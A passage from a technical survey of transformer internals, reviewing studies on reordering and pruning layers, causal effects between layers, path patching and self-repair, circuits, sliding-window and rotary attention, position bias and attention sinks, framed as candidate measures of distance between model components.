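In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes. They kept the first and last few layers in place and rearranged the ones between, mainly in Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They did not retrain the Llama model. The table ranks the changes by how much they hurt average performance on standard benchmarks.

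| Change to the middle layers | Damage (1 = least) |
|---|---|
| Run them all on the same input, average the results, and repeat three times | 1 |
| Run them in random order | 2 |
| Run them in reverse order | 3 |
| Run them all on the same input once and average the results | 4 |
| Skip them | 5 |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | 6 |

Skipping the layers hurt performance more than running them in the wrong order, so the layers are still useful on inputs they never received in training. But they are not interchangeable, because replacing them with copies of one layer hurt performance even more than skipping them.

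Running a block of layers in random order did less damage than running it in reverse. Reversing the block keeps the distance between every pair of layers but flips their order, while a random order scrambles the distances but leaves about half the pairs in their original order. This suggests that which of two layers comes first matters more than how many layers lie between them. Sun and colleagues likewise suggest that a random order does less damage because it is more consistent with the trained order.

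The two parallel versions are harder to interpret. If 20 layers run side by side and their outputs are averaged, each layer's write is a twentieth of its usual size. Repeating the block makes up for some of this, and Sun and colleagues found that the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. Some of the damage from running layers in parallel may therefore come from the smaller writes rather than from the layers' lack of access to one another's output.

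Layer order mattered most for reasoning. Running the middle layers in parallel degraded performance gradually on every benchmark except a set of mathematical word problems, where performance fell steeply. Some computations may therefore require these layers to run in sequence, even if processing most text does not.

### Pruning the deep layers

Pruning permanently removes layers so that a model needs fewer computing resources to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for the block of $n$ consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, measured by the angle between the two vectors at the last token. They deleted that block and usually retrained the model briefly to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side.

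Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat as the models lost more layers, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. The best blocks to remove were usually deep in the network. The simpler rule of deleting the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well after retraining.

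These numbers are weak evidence of which layers the original model used, because retraining lets the remaining layers adapt and a knowledge quiz tests only part of what a model does. Prediction error on ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed, and any pruning hurt performance on mathematical word problems.

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), long reasoning was much more sensitive to layer removal. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU declined gradually, but its score on a mathematics competition, where solutions run to thousands of tokens, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. The model normally does better when it can write a longer solution, but it lost this benefit with two or three layers removed, and retraining on up to 10,000 worked examples did not restore it. The pruned models often repeated the same deduction, or the same doubt about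 a step, again and again.

Small errors can build up over a long text. If removing a layer added a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, a one-token answer would almost never be affected, but only about 2% of 4,000-token solutions would be free of such errors. Late layers also influence later steps through the tokens they help choose, so a layer with little effect within one forward pass can have a large effect on the finished text.

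### How much a skipped layer changes later layers

All of these tests measure the model's output. A distance between layers needs to say how much one layer affects another, and Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this directly. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten mathematical word problems. They ran each problem normally, ran it again without layer $s$, and compared what every later layer $m$ wrote:

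$$\text{effect}(s \to m) = \frac{\|w_m - \bar w_m\|}{\|w_m\|}$$

Here $w_m$ is layer $m$'s normal write and $\bar w_m$ is its write when layer $s$ is missing. The maximum is taken over tokens and problems so that a connection the model uses only occasionally still shows up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream, but skipping one in the second half changed it little, even by this generous measure. The late layers were still about as important as the early ones for the model's final prediction, so they seem to work largely independently, each adding its own correction to the next-token probabilities. In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a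 few layers at the very top.

Layers 60 and 61 can be adjacent even though layer 61 writes nearly the same vector with or without layer 60. Layer separation is therefore a misleading measure of causal distance here. The last half of the model contains many components that are close to the unembedding but causally far from one another.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. They used the sign of the cosine between each write and the stream to find the depth at which layers stop erasing what is in the stream and start reinforcing it. This change usually happened between 56% and 75% of the way through, with no clear trend in model size, and its depth stayed roughly the same for harder problems and for versions of the models trained to reason at length. The logit lens began to agree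 with the final top five tokens later, at 86% to 97% of the depth, so the location of a boundary between stages depends heavily on the test used to find it.

The same pattern appears in models trained on proteins. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping many late layers barely changed later computation in larger models. The exception was ESM3, where the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers.

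Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same fraction of total depth, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one. This gives some support for dividing layer numbers by total depth when comparing models, at least within one family.

### Measuring one connection at a time

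The effect of skipping layer 3 reaches layer 30 along a huge number of routes. To isolate the direct connection from layer 3 to layer 30, researchers must change only layer 30's input.

Csordás and colleagues subtracted what one layer writes to the residual stream from a later layer's input, without passing the change on to any other layer, and measured how much the later layer's own write changed. They found strong effects between scattered pairs of layers, some of them far apart. If direct influence faded with layer separation, the strongest effects would cluster among neighbouring layers.

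Path patching applies the same idea to individual components and connects each change to the model's behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" and we want to know whether head $A$ matters to a later component $B$. We run the model on this text and on a second one that says "Italy" instead, and record $A$'s write in both runs, $w_A$ and $w'_A$. We then return to the first text and alter $B$'s input alone:

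$$x'_B = x_B - w_A + w'_A$$

Every other component still receives $w_A$. We recompute $B$'s write, let it affect the components after it, and record how far the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" has changed. That change is the measured effect of the connection from $A$ to $B$ on this text. Using $w'_A$ instead of zero keeps $B$'s input close to something it would normally receive, but it also limits the method to detecting content that differs between the two texts. For example, if $A$ writes that the sentence is in English, both runs contain that information and the patch doesn't change it.

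A virtual weight gives the strength of the connection from $A$ to $B$ for all possible inputs, while path patching gives its effect on one text and one behaviour. The two can disagree because a connection with large weights has no effect if $A$ writes nothing relevant, and one with small weights can change the answer if $B$ is close to a threshold.

Patching every connection separately is expensive, because each one needs its own run. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead:

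$$\Delta_{A \to B} \approx (w'_A - w_A) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial x_B}$$

A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change, so the estimate can be poor when the change is large. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

### How self-repair hides a connection

Later components sometimes compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work on this "self-repair" as evidence that models contain parallel routes to the same result. Such routes would help explain why deleting a layer often has so little effect.

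In a hypothetical model, component $A$ writes 3 units towards the correct answer. Component $B$ runs later and makes up 80% of any shortfall, so it writes $0.8 \times (3 - a)$, where $a$ is the amount it reads from $A$. The score for the correct answer is the sum of the two writes.

| Intervention | $A$'s part of the score | $B$'s part | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
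| Delete $A$ | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Remove $A$ only from the unembedding's input | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Remove $A$ only from $B$'s input | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | +2.4 |
| Delete $B$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Deleting $A$ lowers the score by only 0.6, so its connection to the output looks weak. Path patching shows that this connection carries the whole score of 3, and that a second strong connection, from $A$ to $B$, offsets most of the loss when $A$ is deleted. Deleting $B$ alone doesn't change the score, so $B$ looks useless even though it is a working backup. A measure of closeness based on these deletion effects would place both components far from the output.

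Self-repair affects the experiments above to different degrees. Lad, Sun, Gromov and their colleagues all judged layers by the model's output, where self-repair can hide the effect of an intervention. The layer-to-layer measure of Csordás and colleagues is less vulnerable, because a layer that compensates changes what it writes to the residual stream and so registers as strongly affected. The weak effects they found in the second half of the model are some evidence against large-scale repair there, though the measure could still miss a small correction inside a large write.

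### Circuits depend on the level of detail

A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. If researchers could map circuits reliably, components in the same circuit could reasonably be considered near each other. Such a map would require a circuit to be consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests both requirements.

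The study covers five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it selects the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of its examples. The table compares circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons, using two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

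| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% (EAP-IG), 78% (RelP) | 4% (EAP-IG), 5% (RelP) |
| Extra accuracy lost by deleting a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent between examples, but they include many of the same components for nearly every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. A distance based on these circuits would put the same few blocks near everything. Circuits made of neurons are more specific to each task, but they vary so much between examples that the distance would change with almost every text. Sparse autoencoder latents don't solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as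 neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The results also depend on the attribution method. Component scores from EAP-IG and RelP had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, compared with 56% for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. These figures compare components rather than the connections between them, so they don't directly measure how reliable individual path effects are. They still make it risky to infer a distance from a single attribution map, and such a distance would also fail the independence requirement.

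### Models that change how layers reach one another

Some recent models replace the plain residual stream with hyper-connections, which widen it into several parallel streams. Each layer learns which streams to read, which to write to and how to mix them. The model family in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a constrained form, in which the mixing matrix has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1.

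This design still has a chain of states, with several vectors per position instead of one. It could also produce a genuine loss with depth. Suppose there are two streams, and each mixing step keeps 90% of a stream and takes 10% from the other. Their sum stays the same, but their difference shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step and falls to about 11% after ten steps. That would give layer separation a characteristic length like the one Schoenholz and colleagues found in plain networks. But *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) finds that the mixing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash is close to the identity, so the streams stay almost separate. The model also depends little on the mixing in its late layers.

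Another design lets each layer choose among earlier outputs. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$x_m = \sum_{i<m} \alpha_{i \to m}\, w_i$$

Here $w_0$ is the embedding, and the weights $\alpha_{i \to m}$ add up to 1. The model computes them separately for each token by comparing a learned vector for layer $m$ with each earlier output.

The change undermines the chain of states from the wiring analysis. A single sum no longer screens off the earlier layers, because layer 30 can give layer 3's output a large weight even if layer 29 gave it almost none. A blanket between layers 29 and 30 has to contain every earlier output separately. Each blanket therefore includes all of the previous one, so no information about the earlier layers can be lost, and the Telephone theorem doesn't constrain which features last. A version that uses fewer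 resources adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and keeps only the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses this version, with four ordinary transformer layers per block.

The Kimi Team's experiments also indicate how useful distant layers are. In a model with 16 attention and 16 MLP blocks, they compared the prediction error (lower is better) under different rules of access:

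| What each block can read | Error |
|---|---|
| Plain sum of all earlier outputs | 1.766 |
| All earlier outputs, with fixed learned weights (DenseFormer) | 1.767 |
| Embedding and the last eight outputs, with weights chosen per token | 1.764 |
| All earlier outputs, with weights chosen per token | 1.737 |

Access to only the recent outputs brought almost no gain, so most of the benefit came from access to earlier ones, even though each block on average gave the most weight to the output just before it.

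Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether the weights $\alpha$, a possible measure of closeness, predict causal effects in a 28-layer model of the block type. The model's task was to look up a value in a short list. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell.

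The most recently completed block received about 9% of the weight, but removing it had no detectable effect (a drop of 0.08 in log-probability). Removing older blocks caused a drop of 1.80, almost entirely through attention in the last third of the model, so those late attention layers depended more on distant blocks than on the nearest completed one. Removing the embedding caused the largest drop, 7.25, but nearly all of it came through the early MLPs, which are close to the embedding.

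These results come from one small model that got only 54% of the four-way choices right. Javadov cautions that a source with no measured effect may still carry information that other sources can replace, so redundancy can hide a connection here, as self-repair does in an ordinary transformer.

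## Separation between tokens: text statistics, attention windows and measured reach

All the distances so far run along a model's depth. Token separation runs along the text, and it is the candidate that most resembles physical space. It also meets the independence requirement. In real text, dependence between single symbols falls with separation, but so slowly that no particular number of tokens marks the start of "far away". In ordinary attention, one layer can link a token to any earlier one, however far apart they are. Limiting attention to a window restores a kind of locality, but a single layer with unlimited attention mostly removes it.

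### How fast dependence falls in text

Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, calculated how much one symbol reveals about another that lies $s$ symbols further on. They began with texts whose symbols form a Markov chain. If the first symbol is $a$, the probability that the later one is $b$ has the form

$$P(b \mid a) = \mu_b + \lambda_2^{\,s} A_{ba}$$

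Here $\mu_b$ is how often $b$ occurs overall, $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, and $A_{ba}$ approaches a constant. Only the second term depends on the first symbol. It shrinks exponentially because $|\lambda_2|$ is less than 1 in any process that can get from every symbol to every other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The mutual information then falls as $|\lambda_2|^{2s}$.

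Hidden Markov processes, where each symbol depends on an unseen state and the states form a Markov chain, lose information at least as fast as the chain itself. A longer memory doesn't help much in practice, because a process with an alphabet of four symbols and a memory of 1,000 symbols would need about $10^{602}$ parameters.

A hierarchical grammar behaves differently. It starts from one symbol, replaces it with $q$ new ones that depend on it, replaces each of those with $q$ more, and so on. Two symbols that end up $s$ places apart typically have a common ancestor about $\log_q s$ rounds back, so the path from one to the other through that ancestor has about $2\log_q s$ links. Dependence decays exponentially along the path, at a rate $\gamma$ that the grammar determines, but the path is so short that the result is a power law:

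$$I(s) \sim q^{-\gamma \cdot 2\log_q s} = s^{-2\gamma}$$

Suppose every symbol is a bit, and each link copies it with a 10% chance of error. In a chain, two bits 1,024 places apart have a correlation of about $10^{-99}$. In a grammar with $q = 2$, two bits that far apart are typically only 20 links apart and share about a ten-thousandth of a bit of information, the same as in the telephone example after 20 steps. Each doubling of the separation multiplies this shared information by about 0.41.

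Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between characters in English Wikipedia, a French corpus and articles from the magazine Slate, and found that it fell roughly as a power law with distance in each. Formatting may explain part of this, since the long-range information seemed to come mainly from poems in the French corpus and markup in Wikipedia.

A power law satisfies the loss requirement, but like the fading in random residual networks, it has no characteristic length. The grammar also fails the screening requirement, because distant symbols depend on each other through ancestors that never appear in the text, and the symbols between them don't screen off that dependence. Lin and Tegmark therefore define a causal distance, which counts the links up to a common ancestor and down again. This can differ greatly from token separation. The last word of one chapter and the first word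 of the next are adjacent in the text, but their nearest common ancestor in the hierarchy may be the whole book.

### Pairs of symbols and blocks of text

The dependence between pairs of individual symbols is a poor guide to how large a summary of a passage must be, because the summary has to serve all the text that follows. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this two-point mutual information from the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text.

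The simplest example from Chen and colleagues is a text that repeats one randomly chosen token forever. With a vocabulary of $M$ tokens, any two positions share $\log M$ bits however far apart they are, and so do two blocks of a million tokens. A summary therefore needs to hold just one token, even though the information between distant positions suggests extremely strong long-range dependence. Chen and colleagues also construct two families of Gaussian variables in which the information between two variables falls off as the same power of their separation. The information between blocks grows as a power of block length in one family and only logarithmically in the other. They call it misleading to compare language with critical systems in physics by how two-point information decays, because the information between blocks grows only logarithmically in one-dimensional critical systems.

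To measure blocks of real text, they used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much the first half of a passage helps predict the second. On old books and Wikipedia, the information between the halves of a passage of length $L$ grew as a power law over thousands of tokens:

$$I(X; Y) \sim L^{\beta}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

Estimates of the exponent vary widely. An early estimate, from passages of up to 100 characters, was about 0.5. A later one, based on compression, was about 0.95, which Chen and colleagues consider too high.

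The exponent sets a lower limit on the size of a summary. Let $Z$ be a summary of the first half that screens it off from the second. Then $Z$ must contain everything the first half reveals about the second, so

$$H(Z) \ge I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the summary in bits. When the passage becomes 100 times longer, this minimum grows 10-fold if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 79-fold if it is 0.95. So there is no summary of fixed size that works for texts of every length, which is a problem for a strong reading of abstractability. A weaker reading survives, because as long as $\beta$ is below 1 the minimum is a shrinking fraction of the text. It is only a minimum, though, and a practical summary might have to be much larger. The two blocks also touch, so the measurement includes details that matter only near the boundary. It doesn't tell us how much two passages share across a wide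 gap, which is what natural latents over distant passages would require.

Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models. A model that stores the past in a state of fixed size can't hold the growing amount of information, while a transformer stores new vectors for every token. In their tests on 4,096-token texts from books, GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) did worse than the fixed-state model Mamba (790 million parameters) at early positions but caught up at later ones.

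### What a sliding window restores

Under full causal attention, a head can read every earlier position, so token 1 is one layer away from both token 2 and token 200,000. Counting layers therefore doesn't distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones, and the graph of components has the same problem.

Many current models save memory by giving some layers a sliding window, which lets a head look back only $w$ positions. After one layer, a vector depends on tokens up to $w$ places back. If it depends on tokens up to $(L-1)w$ places back after $L-1$ layers, the next layer can mix in vectors from another $w$ places back, so the reach after $L$ layers is at most

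$$\text{reach} = L \times w$$

*LT2* (2026) gives this proof by induction. Engineers usually count the current token as part of the window, so a window of width $W$ has $w = W - 1$ and an exact reach of $L(W-1)$, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out.

In a model made only of such layers, the vectors at any $w$ consecutive positions, taken at every depth, form a blanket between the tokens before and after them. No head after the group can attend to a position before it, so an earlier token can influence a later position only by changing one of those vectors. If we hold them fixed and edit the earlier text, nothing after the group changes. This screening is only causal, and the two sides may still be statistically related, for example because the same name occurs in both.

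Gemma 4 31B mixes the two kinds of layer. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 60 layers, a 1,024-token window and a 256,000-token context. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model has five local layers for every global one, and since its final layer is global, the first global layer is the sixth. The table gives the fewest layers a token needs to influence a later position.

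| Separation in tokens | Full attention | 60 local layers | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 59 | 6 |
| 200,000 | 1 | Out of reach | 6 |

With local layers alone, the reach would be $60 \times 1{,}023 = 61{,}380$ tokens, less than a quarter of the context. The first five layers reach 5,115 tokens, and one global layer extends the reach to the whole context. All separations beyond 5,115 tokens are therefore equal by this measure. The global layer also removes the blankets, because it can attend across any group of positions.

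*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with an even sharper contrast, with 27 local layers that have a 128-token window and five global layers. If all 32 layers were local, they would reach 4,064 tokens, under 2% of the model's context. *LT2* also describes PowerAttention, a pattern in which each head attends to its local window and to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions back. The pattern's reach grows exponentially with depth, so the number of layers needed to connect two tokens grows only as the logarithm of their separation, much like the path lengths in Lin and Tegmark's grammar.

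### Nominal reach and useful reach

The limit $L \times w$ is the furthest that influence can reach, but actual influence can be much more restricted. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that the effective reach of stacked windows grows much more slowly than the nominal reach and favours recent tokens. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) attributes part of the difficulty of reaching distant tokens to learning, since a model has to pass the content through several rounds of attention.

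*INTRA* (2026) reports a test in which all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B had attention windows of 4,096 tokens, for a nominal reach of about 131,000 tokens. The model had to retrieve facts planted in a long text. It scored a perfect 1.000 when the text was about 4,000 tokens long and 0.111 when it was about 32,000, although the whole text was well within nominal reach. In a separate comparison with narrower windows, the average score was 0.028 when every layer was local and 1.000 when four of the 32 had full attention. Llama-3.1-8B was originally trained with full attention, so a model trained with windows from the start might pass information along better.

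This is some evidence that local layers lose information as the separation between tokens grows. That loss needn't matter in a model that also has global layers, because information a global head can read directly doesn't have to be passed along through successive local layers.

Linear attention layers go further and come closest to the chain that the Telephone theorem assumes. In place of all the earlier vectors, such a layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In the simplified version that Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained, the update is

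$$S_t = \text{Diag}(a_t)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The last term adds the new token's content, and the numbers in $a_t$, each between 0 and 1, shrink the earlier content. All of this layer's information about earlier tokens comes through $S_{t-1}$. If a channel always keeps 99%, half of its content is left after 69 tokens and less than a ten-thousandth after 1,000. A channel that keeps everything could carry a slow-changing fact for much longer, so different kinds of content can have different ranges. But the model computes $a_t$ from the text, which makes any distance based on these rates less independent. Kimi K3 uses a more elaborate version in 69 of its 93 layers, and the other 24 are global layers that can bypass the fading state.

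### What position encodings do with separation

Attention scores by themselves compare only the contents of two vectors. Designers therefore usually add information about position, and some methods penalise separation directly. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes a decay mask that subtracts $ms$ from the score of a token $s$ positions back, where $m$ is fixed. Before the attention weights are rescaled to sum to one, this multiplies the token's weight by $e^{-ms}$. The penalty has a characteristic length of $1/m$ tokens, but a strong enough content match can overcome it.

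Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. A head computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at each possible source, and scores the source by their dot product. RoPE divides both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its token's position. Rotating both vectors by the same amount leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference in position matters. The score for a separation of $s$ is

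$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \cos(\omega_k s + \varphi_k)$$

where $r_k$ is the product of the two pairs' lengths, $\varphi_k$ is the angle between them before rotation and $\omega_k$ is the speed of rotation. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000.

People often say that RoPE makes attention decay with distance. The claim goes back to Su and colleagues, who introduced the method and proved an upper limit on the score, which *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives as

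$$|\text{score}(s)| \le C \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| \sum_{l=1}^{j} e^{i\omega_l s} \right|$$

As $s$ grows, the rotating terms increasingly cancel and the limit falls. The score doesn't necessarily fall too, because it may have started far below the limit.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for any query and any chosen separation, there is a key that gives the highest attention at exactly that separation. For one pair of dimensions with $\omega = 1$ and $\varphi = -1$, the score at separation $s$ is proportional to $\cos(s-1)$, which is 0.54 for the token itself, 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the one before that. The pattern nearly repeats after six tokens, but combining pairs with different rotation speeds can distinguish the nearly equal peaks.

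They also proved that if queries and keys are independent Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every separation. The whole distribution of scores is also the same at every separation, because rotating such a Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution. The familiar decay appears when the query and key already point the same way, as when every entry in both is 1. Rotation can then only lower the score, although it can raise the score for vectors that start out misaligned.

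Barbero and colleagues found both uses of position in Gemma 7B. A few heads used the fastest rotations to attend to the previous or current token. Most of the model mainly used the slowest rotations, which hardly change over short separations and seem to carry information about meaning. Over a long context, even slow rotations add up and disturb that information, so they proposed p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated.

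Gemma 4 uses this method in its global layers. Only a quarter of the pairs rotate there, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains, so three-quarters of the terms in a global head's score don't depend on separation. Kimi K3 has no position encoding, and token order enters through its fading states. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) studies a similar combination, in which windowed layers use RoPE and global layers have no position encoding. In all these designs, local layers handle most of the information about relative position, and attention in the global layers can depend on it less.

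### Where trained models find information

In the best-known measurements of how position affects models' use of context, "Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023) reported that models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5, the drop was more than 20 percentage points. These results are out of date as a measure of ability, but the pattern is still informative. If token separation acted as a distance, models would find it steadily harder to use information from further back, yet they did better with documents at the beginning, the farthest from the question, than with those in the middle.

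In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. They placed the one useful document among 20 at each of five depths and asked 500 questions per language. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst depths, in percentage points.

| Model, without extended reasoning | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
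| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most models still showed the U shape, but it was shallow in the larger ones. A two-point gap is ten questions out of 500, so some of it could be chance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were even more consistent across depths.

Harder tasks can still produce large gaps. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a mathematical word problem in the middle or at the end of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of other material and compared models' accuracy at the two positions. Three of the four newest models stayed within 6 points, even at 64,000 tokens, when the other material was problems with worked solutions. But all four did 16 to 56 points worse in the middle when those problems were unanswered. At 8,000 tokens, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro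 solved 100% of problems at the end and 68% in the middle.

Separation alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same with either filler. Similar material seems to interfere with solving the target problem. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers for problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Some of these errors may come from confusion about which problem to answer. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

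*The Position Curse* (2026) emphasises that retrieving something by its place in a sequence is a different skill from retrieving it by its content. The MRCR benchmark puts several identical requests into a long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one, such as the third. With eight such requests in 128,000 tokens, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 13.5%. Both models have five local layers for every global one, so that ratio can't explain the improvement, though Gemma 4 had the advantage of reasoning before it answered.

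Researchers disagree about what causes the U shape. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the architecture alone. Early tokens can feed into every later position, and the last token has its own residual stream, so the middle is at a disadvantage even before training. In the paper's measurements, the valley gets relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) summarises a rival account, in which models adapt to training data that sometimes requires recall of the whole text and sometimes only of recent text. Both accounts could be partly right, but the small gaps in the largest models are hard to reconcile with the first paper's claim that the effect is structurally inevitable.

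Reach follows another pattern in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once and let attention run in both directions. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested one such model, Dream-7B, which was trained on texts of up to 2,000 tokens. Dream-7B retrieved facts perfectly from texts of up to 4,000 tokens. In longer texts it did better with facts near the response, so its reach fell with separation only beyond the lengths at which it worked normally.

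### Why the first token gets so much attention

In many models, a distance between tokens based on attention weights would put the first token close to almost every other token, because the first token gets a large share of the attention whatever its content. Researchers call this an attention sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer.

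A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to some token even when none is useful. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key acts much like a constant bias, drawing attention to that token, and that its value vector, which determines what the head copies, is unusually small. A head can therefore give the first token most of its attention and add very little to the residual stream. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this prevents over-mixing, the same averaging that makes attention-only networks collapse.

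These models still depend on the sink. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes how performance collapses when a sliding window moves past the first few tokens. Keeping four of them permanently visible prevents this. Removing a token can therefore do great damage even though its content is irrelevant, and neither attention weights nor deletion is enough on its own to measure how far away a token's content has an effect.

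Qiu and colleagues gave each head a gate that lets it write almost nothing, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Shrinking this attention sink may not make models use their context more evenly, since Rizwan and colleagues found that the size of the sink and the position bias changed independently in four very small models. The gate also did not reproduce its published effect on the sink at that scale, so their result may not carry over to large models.

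### A model's own record of position

Models can also compute positions that their designers did not supply. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word fits.

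They averaged the residual stream after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 vectors lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Ten learned features covered the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and the next between about 45 and 65. The stretches got wider at higher counts, so the model represents position less precisely further along the line.

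The model also uses this curve. Removing its subspace in an early layer hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one text whose last line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues changed whether the model broke the line by replacing the count with other values in those six dimensions. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset, which lets them detect that the end of the line is near.

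Distance along this curve, unlike token separation, is measured in characters and restarts at every line break, so two tokens 10,000 positions apart have nearly the same place on the curve if both are 40 characters into a line. The curve also ripples, so the angle between two vectors doesn't grow steadily with the difference in count. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further still are slightly similar again. The order of the counts along the curve is still clear.

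## Paths through the attention pattern

A distance based on attention paths depends on how much information the heads move between tokens, which token separation does not measure. It is defined on a graph with a node for every token position at every layer. Each node is connected to the nodes one layer below that it attends to, and the edges carry the attention weights. Two tokens are close if strong routes join them. But researchers define a strong route in several ways, which can give very different results, and the graph changes with every text. Averaging over texts reduces this dependence on the text, but an average that is fully independent of the text is little more than a function of position.

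### Rollout and flow

The two standard measures come from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Both start from a layer's attention weights $A$, averaged over heads. Because the residual stream also carries each token's own vector forward, they add an edge from every token to its previous state and give it the same weight as attention:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

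Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from one node to another and sums these products over all paths, which is the same as multiplying the matrices $M$ of successive layers. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of an edge and finds the maximum flow from one node to another.

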